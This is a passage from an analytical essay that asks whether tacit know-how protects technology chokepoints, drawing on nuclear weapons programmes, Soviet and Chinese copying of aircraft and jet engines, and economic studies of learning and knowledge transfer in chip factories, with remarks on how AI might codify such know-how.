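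The refurbishment was delayed by more than a year, and the GAO put the cost overruns from Fogbank at $69 million. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that the delay also caused logistical problems for the Navy. The full cost of the refurbishment is harder to know because, according to the same report, the NNSA had no consistent way of setting a cost baseline.

Fogbank is weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than it first appears, because the agency lost its experts and also had poor records. Nobody can tell how much good records would have helped. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, blames bad management and denies that the report showed a lack of technical expertise. *Nuclear Weapons* partly supports this view, because it found that the NNSA had recognised the risk and planned for it but did not manage it effectively. People could probably have recorded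 at least some of the lost knowledge in the 1980s if asked. AI that made such records easier to produce would help most with losses like this one.

### Fourteen countries with modest skills

The strongest contrary evidence comes from the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014), a nuclear engineer at MIT, argues that nearly all states could now build a basic version without foreign help. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the study covered 21 centrifuge programmes and included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Fourteen countries had succeeded with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), and Kemp thinks many or most developing countries could muster the same resources today.

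The barrier fell because the basic centrifuge stayed the same while ordinary industry improved. The design dates from the 1960s, when it required the best engineering and manufacturing tools of the time. Those tools later became commonplace, and by Kemp's account the barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Nobody had to leak the original know-how. Dennis describes something similar in biology. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built that skill into a machine that laboratories can buy.

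Kemp and MacKenzie can both be right, because Kemp studied enrichment and MacKenzie studied weapons design. But if Kemp is right, specialised know-how doesn't protect a fixed technology for ever. Immersion DUV lithography, which is about two decades old, should then be easier to reproduce than EUV, and a Chinese firm has begun to make immersion machines in small numbers. A basic centrifuge is enough to enrich uranium for a weapon, but the chip frontier keeps moving, so a country that masters an old process still has to catch up with the new one.

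Kemp's finding that modest skill was enough to build a working centrifuge may not extend to better machines, a limit that matters for chips. Nextgov reports that export controls still hold back the spread of higher-performance centrifuges.

### Rulers, managers and suppliers

Kemp thinks running a research programme is still hard. Libya failed at it, and Iraq possibly did too. The political scientist Jacques Hymans considers this the main reason weapons projects fail or run late. He writes in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that at least half of the nuclear weapons projects states have launched since 1970 have definitively failed, and that the successful ones mostly took far longer than expected, even though equipment and knowledge had spread around the world. In an interview with Keck (*Jacques E. C. Hymans*, 2012), he called it striking that a 1940s technology still gave so many states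 so much trouble.

Hymans argues that rulers in many developing countries spoil their nuclear weapons projects by interfering with them. Scientists who answer to a fearful or impatient leader lose their professional standards, and the project stalls. He builds the case from Iraq, China, Yugoslavia and Argentina. The University of Louisville's *Grawemeyer winner says scientists hold key to nuclear weapons success* (2024) reports his advice to respect scientists and "give them their autonomy". The Soviet project is an awkward exception, because Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's longtime secret police chief, oversaw it and it produced a bomb in four years.

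Alexander Montgomery, another political scientist, also rejects the idea that any state that wants the bomb will soon get it, but puts more weight on know-how. *Ringing in Proliferation* (Montgomery 2005) finds that outside suppliers had not significantly shortened development time for Iran, North Korea or Libya, because all three lacked tacit knowledge. Montgomery therefore recommends putting pressure on the countries at the centre of the supply network, such as Pakistan. North Korea tested its first device in 2006, but Libya never tested one. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had apparently promised Libya a complete production system, but Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used it, and thinks the country would have remained "hostage" to its supplier's skills. Chinese fabs that rely on ASML's engineers for maintenance are in a much stronger position, but they also depend on their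 supplier's skills.

Iraq shows how hard it is to choose between these explanations. From the mid-1970s it had money, trained staff, ample computing power and a thorough collection of published research, and it bought much of its equipment from Western companies. By 1991 it had no weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame a shortage of skilled people and conclude that buying the machines did not supply the skill to use them, while Hymans blames the regime. Israel's bombing of the main reactor in 1981 also forced the programme onto a harder path.

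Management and tacit knowledge may not be rival explanations. The know-how exists in teams that have worked together for years. A manager who protects such a team gives it time to learn, while a ruler who frightens or scatters it destroys its know-how. AI could answer a team's technical questions, but it wouldn't stop a minister from imposing a political deadline.

Dennis calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. Programmes without it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. That fits most of the record, though it is easy to judge a state's determination by whether it succeeded, and Iraq did not get a bomb despite giving its programme high priority for some fifteen years. Nobody has a reliable figure for the length of the delay, because nearly every programme had to produce its nuclear material while it designed the weapon, and some had far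 more money and urgency than others. MacKenzie and Spinardi decline to estimate how many years the design takes for this reason.

### A few bombs and millions of chips

A weapons programme succeeds once it has a few working devices. Its staff can build each one by hand, throw away inferior parts and spend whatever the government allows. But a fab has to get hundreds of steps right on wafer after wafer, at a price that customers or the state will pay.

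Small differences in skill therefore matter much more in a fab. Suppose that a chip needs 500 steps and that a flaw at any of them ruins it. If an experienced team spoils one chip in 1,000 at each step, about 61% survive (0.999^500). If a team spoils five in 1,000, only 8% do. A government that wants a few thousand chips for its missiles could accept 8%, but to make millions of AI chips it would have to process more than seven times as many wafers as the experienced team, using machines that it may not be able to buy.

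Delay also matters more for chips than for nuclear weapons. A bomb still deters an enemy if it arrives five years late, but a chip process that late is roughly two generations behind, and it stays there if the leaders keep moving at the same speed. Know-how that only slows a rival could therefore protect a chip chokepoint for as long as the frontier advances, even though it failed to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union or China. The protection would weaken if frontier progress slowed, or if larger numbers of older chips proved good enough for powerful AI.

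In other ways the nuclear record probably exaggerates the difficulty of rebuilding missing know-how. Weapons designers learned from rare and very expensive tests that destroyed the nearest instruments. Engineers in a fab can try a new setting, measure the wafers and try again, so they can learn faster, and an AI system has far more data to learn from. Chip engineers also change employers more freely than weapons designers, and toolmakers train their customers. China already has working fabs, a large home market and a government willing to cover losses, which lets its engineers practise while they produce, whereas Iraq had nothing comparable.

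The nuclear cases are a better guide to China building its first working EUV machine than to it producing many reliable ones. Like a first bomb, the first machine only has to work, and a state can commit money and people to it regardless of cost. To supply an AI industry, China would then need dozens of machines that ran reliably day and night, and no nuclear programme had to do anything comparable.

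## Copying aircraft and jet engines

The Soviet scientists who copied the first American atomic bomb had only a spy's papers to work from, but Soviet aircraft designers had actual aircraft. On 29 July 1944 a B-29, the most advanced American bomber of the war, made an emergency landing at Vladivostok, and two more landed there later that year. Stalin kept all three, and in June 1945 he ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the aircraft exactly within two years.

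Aircraft and their engines show how much a copier gains from having the object itself, or a licence and help from its maker. They also resemble chipmaking machines more than bombs do, because they have to work repeatedly for years.

### Two years to copy a bomber

Tupolev's team dismantled one B-29, kept a second for reference and continued to fly the third. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R.*, the team analysed and photographed about 105,000 parts, a thousand draftsmen made 40,000 drawings, and more than 900 factories, institutes and other organisations took part. The copy, called the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947. Early aircraft had overheating engines, runaway propellers and failing landing gear, and the bomber became fully operational only in 1948–49. The fleet reached about 850.

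Tupolev even reproduced a repair patch on the fuselage, so that the secret police could not accuse him of disobeying Stalin. But where an exact copy was impractical, he changed the design. The B-29's aluminium skin was a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 mm) thick, and Soviet mills could not roll sheet to that size. He used sheets between 0.8 and 1.8 mm thick, and the finished bomber weighed only 1% more than the original. Soviet industry could not make the huge tyres either, so agents bought them in the West as war surplus.

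The engine was less of a problem than it might have been, because Soviet factories already had a suitable substitute of their own. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), they had built engines for years under licence from Wright, which made the B-29's engine.

The copy therefore succeeded partly because Soviet industry was already close to being able to build the aircraft, and partly because slightly different skin did not stop a B-29 from flying. Jets soon made the Tu-4 obsolete, but Soviet factories kept the new materials and manufacturing methods they had learned from the project.

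### From complexity to experience

Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that a country would find it far harder to do the same with a modern fighter. They dispute the common assumption in their field that a latecomer can save time and money by copying the leader. Many scholars expected global trade and computer hacking to make copying even easier, but Gilli and Gilli think that growing complexity has outweighed both.

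Their argument begins with the machines. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 runs on 5.6 million. Each added component can interfere with those already there. If any two could conflict, *n* components would have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible conflicts, so ten times as many components would mean about a hundred times as many conflicts. (Gilli and Gilli call the growth exponential, which is too strong, and most pairs of components never affect each other.)

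Engineers have to find and remove these conflicts, a task called systems integration. Calculation helps, but they still have to build prototypes, test them, fix what fails and check that the fix has not broken something else. Computer models failed to predict one problem with the F/A-18 fighter and were little help in solving it, so the manufacturer went back to long tests on the ground and in the air.

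The testing gives engineers experience that a copier lacks. They remember which design choices failed and why, but they learn this in no particular order and rarely write it all down. As in Britain's bomb project, the know-how is spread over many people. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35.

A country that wants to copy such a machine can't easily obtain the experience, and it needs a great deal of absorptive capacity to use whatever it does obtain. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce could move from cars to a reliable aircraft engine within a year. This is much harder now because modern weapons need specialised tools and skills that civilian factories don't have. Soviet spies once obtained information about how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

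But the number of parts can't be the whole explanation. The B-29 had 105,000 parts, about as many as an EUV machine is usually said to have, and Tupolev's team copied it in two years. Tolerances matter more. Tupolev could vary the thickness of the skin by a millimetre, but three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible on radar. The tolerances inside an EUV machine are far smaller, which is one reason Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, doubt that even a smuggled machine would let China build its own.

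Gilli and Gilli also wrote that AI could complement human creativity and intuition but not replace them. They were judging the AI of 2019, so this is now one of the weaker parts of the article. But their account suggests that better AI would help a newcomer most by predicting conflicts between components before anyone builds a prototype.

### A battleship and a stealth fighter

Gilli and Gilli test their theory on two rising powers. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a new kind of battleship that was faster than older ones and had two to three times their firepower. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and its naval chief had held back research on the turbines that drove the new ship. Germany still caught up within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3% of German shells hit their targets, compared with 2.45% of British shells.

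Germany also had an excellent chemical industry and the steelmaker Krupp, whose six-inch armour was about as good as eight-inch British plate. Germany's quick success is therefore evidence for the value of a strong industrial base as well as for the simplicity of battleships.

China's attempt to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005, went more slowly, even though China had far more help than Germany. According to Gilli and Gilli, Chinese hackers accessed some 50 terabytes of Pentagon data, including designs of stealth fighters. China also obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia, and Russian experts taught Chinese workers to build the Su-27 fighter. China began work on its own stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s and put it into service in 2017. Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior to the F-22, with weak engines, unreliable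 flight software and a shape that radar could detect from the sides and rear.

The J-20 also wasn't much cheaper than the F-22. They cite estimates of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22. They put the saving at 14–20%, but those estimates imply 16–30%.

The comparison of development times is less clear than they suggest. The F-22 also took about twenty years, so China was no faster than the United States. But the Americans had already built stealth aircraft, while China had built only fighters based on Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s. If China covered more ground in the same time, foreign help probably saved it some years. *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology For The J-20* (The Aviationist, 2023) quotes an analyst named McInnis, who thinks that Russian help and espionage together cut China's lag from 20–30 years to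 10–15. That is one person's estimate, but if it is about right, copying still left China at least ten years behind.

### Thirty years with a British engine

China's first aircraft engine, a copy of a simple Soviet piston engine called the M-11, went from approval to trial production in seven months in 1954, according to Alpha Defense's *The Dragon's Combustion Chamber* (2026). Later copies were harder. When Chinese engineers tried to build the Soviet MiG-21 fighter, they found that the Soviet documents were incomplete. They took several of the aircraft apart and, by their own count, solved 249 major problems, according to Air Power Asia's *Design Copies* (2020).

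In 1975 China signed an agreement with Rolls-Royce to produce the Spey Mk 202, a British fighter engine of the 1960s. China assembled a batch from British parts, but MiGFlug's *Xian JH-7 Flying Leopard* dates reliable Chinese manufacture to the mid-2000s. China Defense Blog's *JH-7A's WS-9 Qinling engine* (2010) cites a report in the army newspaper *PLA Daily* that the Chinese version became entirely domestic only in the spring of 2009. This took more than thirty years even though a licence should be the easiest kind of transfer, since the owner supplies the documents and has agreed to help.

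Missing know-how probably accounts for only part of those three decades. The JH-7, the fighter-bomber that uses the engine, did not exist even as a prototype until August 1988, according to Airforce Technology, so the factory had little reason to make the engine in quantity for the first 13 years. Full domestic production is a strict test, because an engine with a few imported parts still works. It is also unclear how closely China followed the licence. The commentary site StrategyPage (2010) reports that China tried to reverse-engineer the Spey, failed, and went back to Rolls-Royce for help.

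Even so, the case shows how much a licence can leave out. In the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli lists small mistakes that can ruin a modern weapon, including impurities in a cast turbine blade and slight differences in the diameter of its cooling holes. A manufacturer can get the right diameter from a drawing, but not the skill to drill thousands of identical holes.

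China had similar trouble with its own engines. It broke off its licence agreement with Russia for the Su-27 in 2004 and built its own version, but at one point the Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with every 400 hours for the original engines. China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, according to Gilli and Gilli. In 2015 the advanced engine meant for the J-20 exploded in a ground test, and three years later engineers reportedly still didn't know the main cause.

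### Is a stealth fighter a fair test?

The military scholar Robert Farley accepted much of this but thought the theory covered too little. In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), he pointed out that many of the weapons that worry governments, such as cruise and ballistic missiles, are much easier to make than a stealth fighter. China's record supports his point. Trimble notes in *The Weekly Debrief* that since 2015 China has deployed a missile with a longer range than the best American air-to-air missile made by Raytheon, and has beaten the United States to a manoeuvring hypersonic weapon.

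Farley also objected to the choice of cases. He argued that the *Dreadnought* mostly combined existing technologies, whereas stealth needed new research, so Germany had the easier task for reasons unrelated to the period. Gilli and Gilli answered in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that the battleship was the most complex weapon of its time and used new parts. They added that the F-22 also improved on existing technology, since the older F-117 looked as big as a golf ball on radar and the F-22 looks as big as a marble. The reply weakens the objection, but two cases a century apart still differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of complexity.

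A third objection matters more for chips. Farley noted that the article leaves out export controls and intellectual property law, which also keep technology from spreading. Some of China's delay may therefore be due to parts and tools that it was not allowed to buy. The delay may be a fair guide to what a chokepoint can achieve through know-how and legal barriers together, but it is a poor guide to the effect of know-how alone.

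Farley had also observed that China was ahead of every country except the United States. Gilli and Gilli replied in the second part of *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that second place may be worth little in a contest between aircraft and radar, because a few loose fasteners can reveal an otherwise nearly perfect aircraft. This argument applies poorly to chips, because second-best processors still work and a buyer can make up for some of their weakness by using more of them.

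Political scientists objected more generally that a state with enough will can master almost anything. Gilli and Gilli told Gady that some skills take years of practice however badly a government wants them, and that China had worked on this type of fighter engine since the 1980s. The Tu-4 shows that will can succeed, but Stalin's engineers were copying a machine that tolerated more error.

The article also criticised Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had warned that closer ties with commercial industry could make military technology increasingly "lootable". Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh replied in *International Security*, which had published the article (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019, *Correspondence*). MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) gives copying more credit than Gilli and Gilli do, attributing most of the Chinese military's capabilities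 to its strategy of absorbing foreign technology, but agrees that advanced systems are difficult to copy.

### Chinese aircraft since 2019

China has made a lot of progress since the article appeared. *I Have Studied Fighter Jets for 3 Decades*, in National Security Journal, reports about 250 J-20s in service, more than the 185 American F-22s, though the United States also has hundreds of F-35s. Three of the four J-20s at the 2018 Zhuhai air show had Russian engines, but J-20s with Chinese engines performed there in 2021. The WS-15, the more powerful engine that China had wanted for the J-20 from the start, was apparently flying in one by 2023. China doesn't publish failure rates or overhaul intervals for these engines, so outsiders in 2026 can't tell how close they come to American ones.

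Two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft appeared in public on 26 December 2024, according to The War Zone's *What China's Next Generation Stealth Jet Reveal Really Means*. A former Australian intelligence analyst wrote for the Lowy Institute that people generally underestimate how quickly China's armed forces are changing. The new aircraft don't prove that China has taken the lead, because the United States was reportedly flying its own next-generation demonstrators as early as 2019, according to Asia Times.

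These developments fit Gilli and Gilli's central claim fairly well. They argued that China could not catch up in a fraction of the time or at a fraction of the cost, not that it was bound to fail. China got its engines after about four decades of work and more than $20 billion. But Gilli and Gilli did not say how long the delay should last, so almost any late success would fit their claim. A country that started far behind and matched a leading machine within a few years would be evidence against it.

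Their more specific judgements have held up less well. They cited experts who thought China was unlikely to narrow the engine gap soon, and they took the J-20's canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, as a sign of poor design. Chomsky's *Chinese criticism of reported F-47 canards highlights wider debate* describes reports that the newest American fighter may also have canards.

China may also still lag in how it uses the aircraft. According to a US Air Force analysis covered in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), American success came from combining stealth with the rest of an air campaign, while China has concentrated on the technology.

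Gilli and Gilli treat the years China spent copying mainly as lost time, but those years also trained its engineers. Building the Tu-4 had done the same for Soviet industry. A country that fails to copy a machine quickly may eventually learn to design its own, and a chokepoint that delays a rival by ten years also gives its engineers that long to practice.

The leader can lose know-how too, as the United States did with Fogbank. The country stopped making the F-22 in 2011, and in 2017 an Air Force study found that restarting production would cost about $10 billion, a quarter of the purchase cost of the whole fleet. Presumably some of that money would pay for relearning, though much would go to tools and suppliers.

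## Learning and transfer in chip factories

The evidence on copied aircraft and engines consists mostly of dates and estimates, but chip production is better documented. A fab tests every chip it makes, so its managers know what share of them work, and market researchers have tracked prices and sales of memory chips since the 1970s. Economists have used such records to measure how much a company learns from making chips, and how much of that learning reaches its rivals.

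### What a few more defects cost

The simplest model of yield assumes that defects land on the wafer at random and that a single defect ruins a chip. If each chip has an area of *A* square centimetres and the process leaves *D* defects per square centimetre, the average chip has *A* × *D* defects. The yield *Y*, the share of chips with no defect at all, is then

*Y* = exp(−*A*·*D*)

A large AI chip has an area of about 8 cm², close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. In a fab with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 45% of these chips work, compared with about 2% in a fab with 0.5. Roughly 65 of the chips fit on a wafer, so the first fab gets about 29 good chips per wafer and the second gets about one.

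Defects lower the yield of small chips much less than that of large ones. If the same two fabs made a 1 cm² phone processor, their yields would be 90% and 61%. A company can therefore run a respectable business in phone chips with a process that is almost useless for large AI chips, and a reported yield means little without the chip's size.

Yields also depend on the age of the process. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, tabulated the yields that buyers reported for their orders between 2005 and 2008. Yields were above 75% for every order from China, 89% of orders from Taiwan and 78% of orders from the United States. China did better than Taiwan on this measure because it mostly made older kinds of chip, while Taiwan was making the newest, which it had not yet learned to make well.

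Real yields are usually higher than the formula predicts. Defects tend to cluster, so several may hit one chip and miss its neighbours. Designers also add spare circuits, and sellers can switch off a faulty part and sell the rest of the chip. A weaker manufacturer can also split a large design into smaller chips. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, chips of 2 cm² have a yield of 37%, and the fab can discard the bad ones before joining the good ones. Splitting the design moves part of the difficulty into packaging, where the leader is also very good. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, puts TSMC's yield above 98% for the method that mounts AI processors beside their memory.

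### Twenty per cent with every doubling

Chipmakers cut their costs largely by raising yield. Irwin and Klenow (1994) report in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* that a company may have to throw away up to 90% of its output early in a chip's life and less than 10% later. They cite an estimate that yield accounted for roughly 80% of the cost of making one type of memory chip in 1982.

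Economists describe this improvement with a learning curve. If *Q* is the number of units a company has made so far and *c*₁ is the cost of the first one, the cost of the next is

*c*(*Q*) = *c*₁·*Q*^(−*b*)

Every doubling of output multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). At a learning rate of 20%, this factor is 0.8, so *b* is log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32.

The industry's traditional figure of 28% came from comparing average prices with total output between 1964 and 1975. This method is crude because prices also fall when new competitors arrive. Irwin and Klenow had better data, with quarterly prices and shipments from 1974 to 1992 for 32 companies and seven generations of DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers. They had no data on companies' costs, so they inferred them from market shares. If all companies sell the same product at the same price and each chooses its output to maximise profit,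 those with larger market shares must have lower costs. Under their assumption about demand, a company with 18% of the market has a marginal cost about 10% below the price, after allowing for the value of what it learns from each sale.

The learning rate ranged from 10% to 27% across the different chips and averaged 20%. To measure how much companies learned from each other, Irwin and Klenow estimated the fraction of other companies' output that counted toward a company's own experience. A fraction of one would mean that a company learned as much from its rivals' output as from its own. The estimates averaged 0.28 for rivals in the same country and 0.32 for foreign ones, so a company learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as it did when a rival made one.

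The result only partly supports the idea that know-how stays put. The rest of the world had usually made more than three times as many chips as any single company, so a typical company gained more experience from all its rivals together than from its own production. National borders made no measurable difference to this learning. The data also showed no sign that Japanese companies learned faster than others, though many Americans believed at the time that they did.

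The estimates also do not show how much of the learning was tacit. Rivals could have learned through joint ventures, engineers who changed jobs or conversations between engineers. The knowledge that stayed within a company includes recipes it had written down and kept secret.

The estimates behind the average are also somewhat unstable. When Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to fall with time as well as with experience, the learning rate for the 1-megabit chip dropped from 18% to about 1%, and the rate for the 4-megabit chip rose from 19% to 32%. Output accumulates as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, which also uses data on DRAM, finds less learning once it takes into account that companies sell several generations at once. It also finds that companies learn most at the start of a chip's life.

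### Illustration: how far behind an entrant starts

Suppose a market leader has made 900 units of a chip and an entrant has made none. Both have a learning rate of 20%, and their first units would have cost the same. If the entrant can count a third of the leader's output as experience, it starts with the equivalent of 300 units. Its unit cost is then (900/300)^0.32 times the leader's, or about 42% higher.

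Suppose the leader's know-how becomes easier to codify, perhaps because an AI system can turn engineers' notes into usable guidance, and this guidance reaches the entrant. If the share rises to two thirds, the entrant starts with the equivalent of 600 units and its cost is only about 14% higher than the leader's. Making 300 units itself while the leader made none would have narrowed the gap by the same amount. In this model codification substitutes for practice, so it helps most when a company can't practise much.

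AI could also widen the gap by making experience more valuable, because the leader has more of it. If AI helped both companies learn more from each unit and raised the learning rate to 30%, both would have lower costs, but an entrant with a third of the leader's experience would start with unit costs 76% higher than the leader's, instead of 42% higher.

The model leaves out whether the entrant can produce at all, which matters most for a chokepoint. A company that can't buy an essential machine, or whose first thousand wafers contain no working chips, has nothing to sell and little to learn from, so the 42% figure doesn't apply to it. The model also assumes that a company has to care about its costs. A gap of 42% would ruin most private firms, but a government that wants its own chips can pay the difference. SMIC's 5 nm chips already have a cost disadvantage of about that size.

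### A smaller share for today's contract chipmakers

Irwin and Klenow studied memory chips, which are a standard product, and their data end in 1992. Goldberg and colleagues studied the contract manufacturers, or foundries, that make processors for companies like Nvidia. They used 17,089 survey responses from chip-design companies about the prices and quantities of their orders between 2004 and 2019. They estimated a learning rate of 22%, close to the older figure, but found that a foundry learned about seven times as much from its own output as from an equal amount of output at a foreign foundry. With these estimates, the entrant in the illustration would start with about twice the leader's costs.

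Goldberg and colleagues estimated the learning rate indirectly. When they assumed that foundries learned only from their own output of the same kind of chip, the estimate was 4%. It rose to 12% when they let foundries also learn from the other kinds of chip they made, and to 22% when they added learning from abroad. The evidence for learning from abroad is that latecomers entered the market at lower prices than Taiwan and Japan, the early leaders, and that China's prices then fell more slowly. Subsidies for early production could create the same pattern. They can't rule this out for China, although they found that latecomers in other countries also entered at lower prices.

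Goldberg and colleagues suspect that customers and suppliers carry much of the knowledge. A chip designer that has solved a problem with one foundry may take the solution to the next one. If TSMC and ASML improve a step together, other foundries may benefit the next time they deal with ASML. They stress that companies can also choose to withhold such help. Their estimate comes from years when China's foundries could deal with most of the world's designers and toolmakers. Export controls restrict knowledge as well as machines, even when no rule mentions knowledge, so a company under them today probably learns less from foreign production than the estimate suggests.

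A leading chipmaker can also give up profit early in a chip's life to win more orders and gain experience. Taiwan's foundries did this, and by the same estimates their chips would have cost about 9% more if they had ignored the value of that experience when setting prices. The lower prices make it harder for a latecomer to win the orders it needs to learn.

### Starting again with each generation

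If experience helped with only one generation of chips, every new generation would give newcomers a fresh chance. This was roughly true of memory chips. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation clearly helped with the next in only two of seven cases. When the industry moved to 64-kilobit chips, seven companies entered the market without having made the previous generation, and five others left.

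Processors seem to be different. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that a foundry making one kind of chip gains almost a fifth as much useful experience with a second kind as it would by making the second kind. Cabral and Leiblein (2001), in *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing*, found that companies with experience of the previous generation of manufacturing technology were more likely to adopt a new one, but found no evidence that experience with still older technologies helped.

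Every wafer that China's SMIC makes at 7 nm should help it with 5 nm. An export control that kept it three generations behind would do more lasting harm to its learning, because its experience would be less relevant to the frontier. But the memory companies that skipped a generation show that a newcomer doesn't always need to go through every one.

### Why practice alone is not enough

Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that the improvement described by the learning curve comes from deliberate work to raise yields and cut costs. Engineers analyse failures, change something and check whether the change helped. A fab that produced the same number of wafers without this work would improve much less.

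Engineers' time therefore limits learning. Hatch and Mowery found that when a fab introduced a new process, its existing processes improved more slowly because engineers were busy fixing faults in the new one. AI could relieve this shortage if it took over part of the analysis, and chipmakers already use software for some of it. Computing began to change this work long before language models. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), David Mowery linked significant advances in chip manufacturing and design to the use of computers.

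Hatch and Mowery also studied what happens when a company moves a new process from the plant that developed it to the factory that will use it. Some knowledge is lost because it applies only to the place where the engineers gained it. The companies that did best had a plant dedicated to development, kept it close to the factory and installed the same equipment in both.

This is some of the best evidence that the difficulty is more than secrecy. The two plants belong to the same company, which wants the transfer to succeed and can send any document or person it likes. The missing knowledge may still be possible to write down. A process may depend on a detail of the building or of one machine, and engineers may not discover this until they try the process elsewhere. The builders of the TEA laser had the same problem with the length of a wire.

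### Copying everything because nobody knows what matters

By the 1990s, Intel was dealing with this problem across its factories through a policy called "Copy Exactly!". Each new factory reproduced the development plant's machines, settings and procedures as closely as possible. Engineers who thought of an improvement at one site had to get it approved and then introduced at the other sites as well. Intel engineers reported that new factories matched the development plant's yield almost from the start, whereas earlier transfers had needed a long period of adjustment.

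Under the policy, engineers copy every detail, so they don't need to know which ones matter. This transfers know-how without anyone having to explain it. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (2001), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, similarly conclude that success with a new process depends on reproducing complex routines within a company. The policy's drawback is that a factory with a good idea can't adopt it until all the others do.

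A rival can't use this method, because it needs free access to a working fab, the same machines and people who will answer questions. IBM used another way to share know-how inside a company. According to an account that Irwin and Klenow quote, its plants in Sindelfingen, Germany, and Burlington, Vermont, were making the same 64-kilobit memory chip in the early 1980s. Engineers measured each cause of lost yield separately, compared the two plants in detail and raised the yield at both. Their measurements made part of the difference between the plants explicit. AI could extend IBM's method by finding such differences in the machines' data, but it would need data from both plants, which only the owner has.

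### What RCA taught Taiwan

In 1976 the American electronics company RCA agreed to license a chipmaking process to a government research institute in Taiwan and to train its engineers. A few dozen of them went to the United States, worked in RCA's plants and came home to run a pilot factory. According to Taiwanese accounts, the factory's yield reached about 70% within roughly six months, higher than RCA's own. The institute later spun off two companies, United Microelectronics in 1980 and TSMC in 1987.

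RCA's process was already outdated in 1976, and Taiwan's chipmakers took more than two decades to reach the frontier. The transfer gave them a working factory and people who knew how to improve it. Taiwan had also prepared for the transfer. Goldberg and colleagues note that it had set up a semiconductor physics laboratory when its industry only assembled chips.

Other Asian countries bought foreign know-how in different ways. Japan's trade ministry decided which companies could license American technology, and in 40% of cases it forced changes that favoured the Japanese side. Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai of South Korea made 22 technology agreements with foreign companies between 1983 and 1985 and bought American firms for access to their engineers. Japanese companies shared much less with the Koreans than American companies did, because the Japanese expected the Koreans to become competitors.

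Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. China has been trying since the 1960s, but for most of that time struggled to attract the foreign partners it wanted. One explanation the researchers cite is that its home market was too small until the 2010s to give it much bargaining power. Their finding supports the view that outside help is very important, but almost every country that succeeded could get help, so there are few examples of a rich and determined country that had to manage without it.

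### Stolen chips in the Soviet bloc

The Soviet Union tried to learn chipmaking without willing teachers. In the 1960s a Soviet student brought home a Texas Instruments integrated circuit from the United States. The historian Chris Miller recounts in *Chip War* (2022) that the electronics minister, Alexander Shokin, ordered engineers to copy it exactly and gave them three months. Stalin had given much the same order for the B-29 bomber, but copying worked less well as a long-term policy.

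Engineers can learn most of what they need to build a bomber by taking one apart, but examining a chip under a microscope shows the circuit and not the temperatures, gases and timings used to make it, or the purity of the materials. Soviet engineers did make working copies of American chips, but by the time they could produce one in quantity, American companies had usually moved on to a better one. Copying also gave Soviet engineers little practice in developing their own chips.

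East Germany's record is more mixed. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson used the records of its foreign intelligence service, which list the information informants supplied between 1970 and 1989. They compared the flow of information about each industry with that industry's productivity gap between East and West Germany. The gap narrowed more in industries about which informants had supplied more information. They estimate that the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage.

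Stolen documents were useful even without the people who wrote them. Most of the benefit came from a small number of very good pieces of information. The benefit was largest in industries that were already close to the West German level, as the theory of absorptive capacity predicts. This suggests that espionage is worth more to China's chip industry today than it was to East Germany's, because Chinese engineers already run advanced fabs.

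The study covers East German industry as a whole, and microelectronics was one of its less successful parts. In September 1988 the Zeiss works in Jena gave East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, a sample of a 1-megabit memory chip. The country had spent billions of marks on its chip programme and secretly obtained Western documents and equipment, yet it only ever made the chip in small numbers, partly because it lacked know-how. Western export controls also kept the best machines out, and the small planned economy could not sell enough chips for workers to learn from making them.

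### One man and his team

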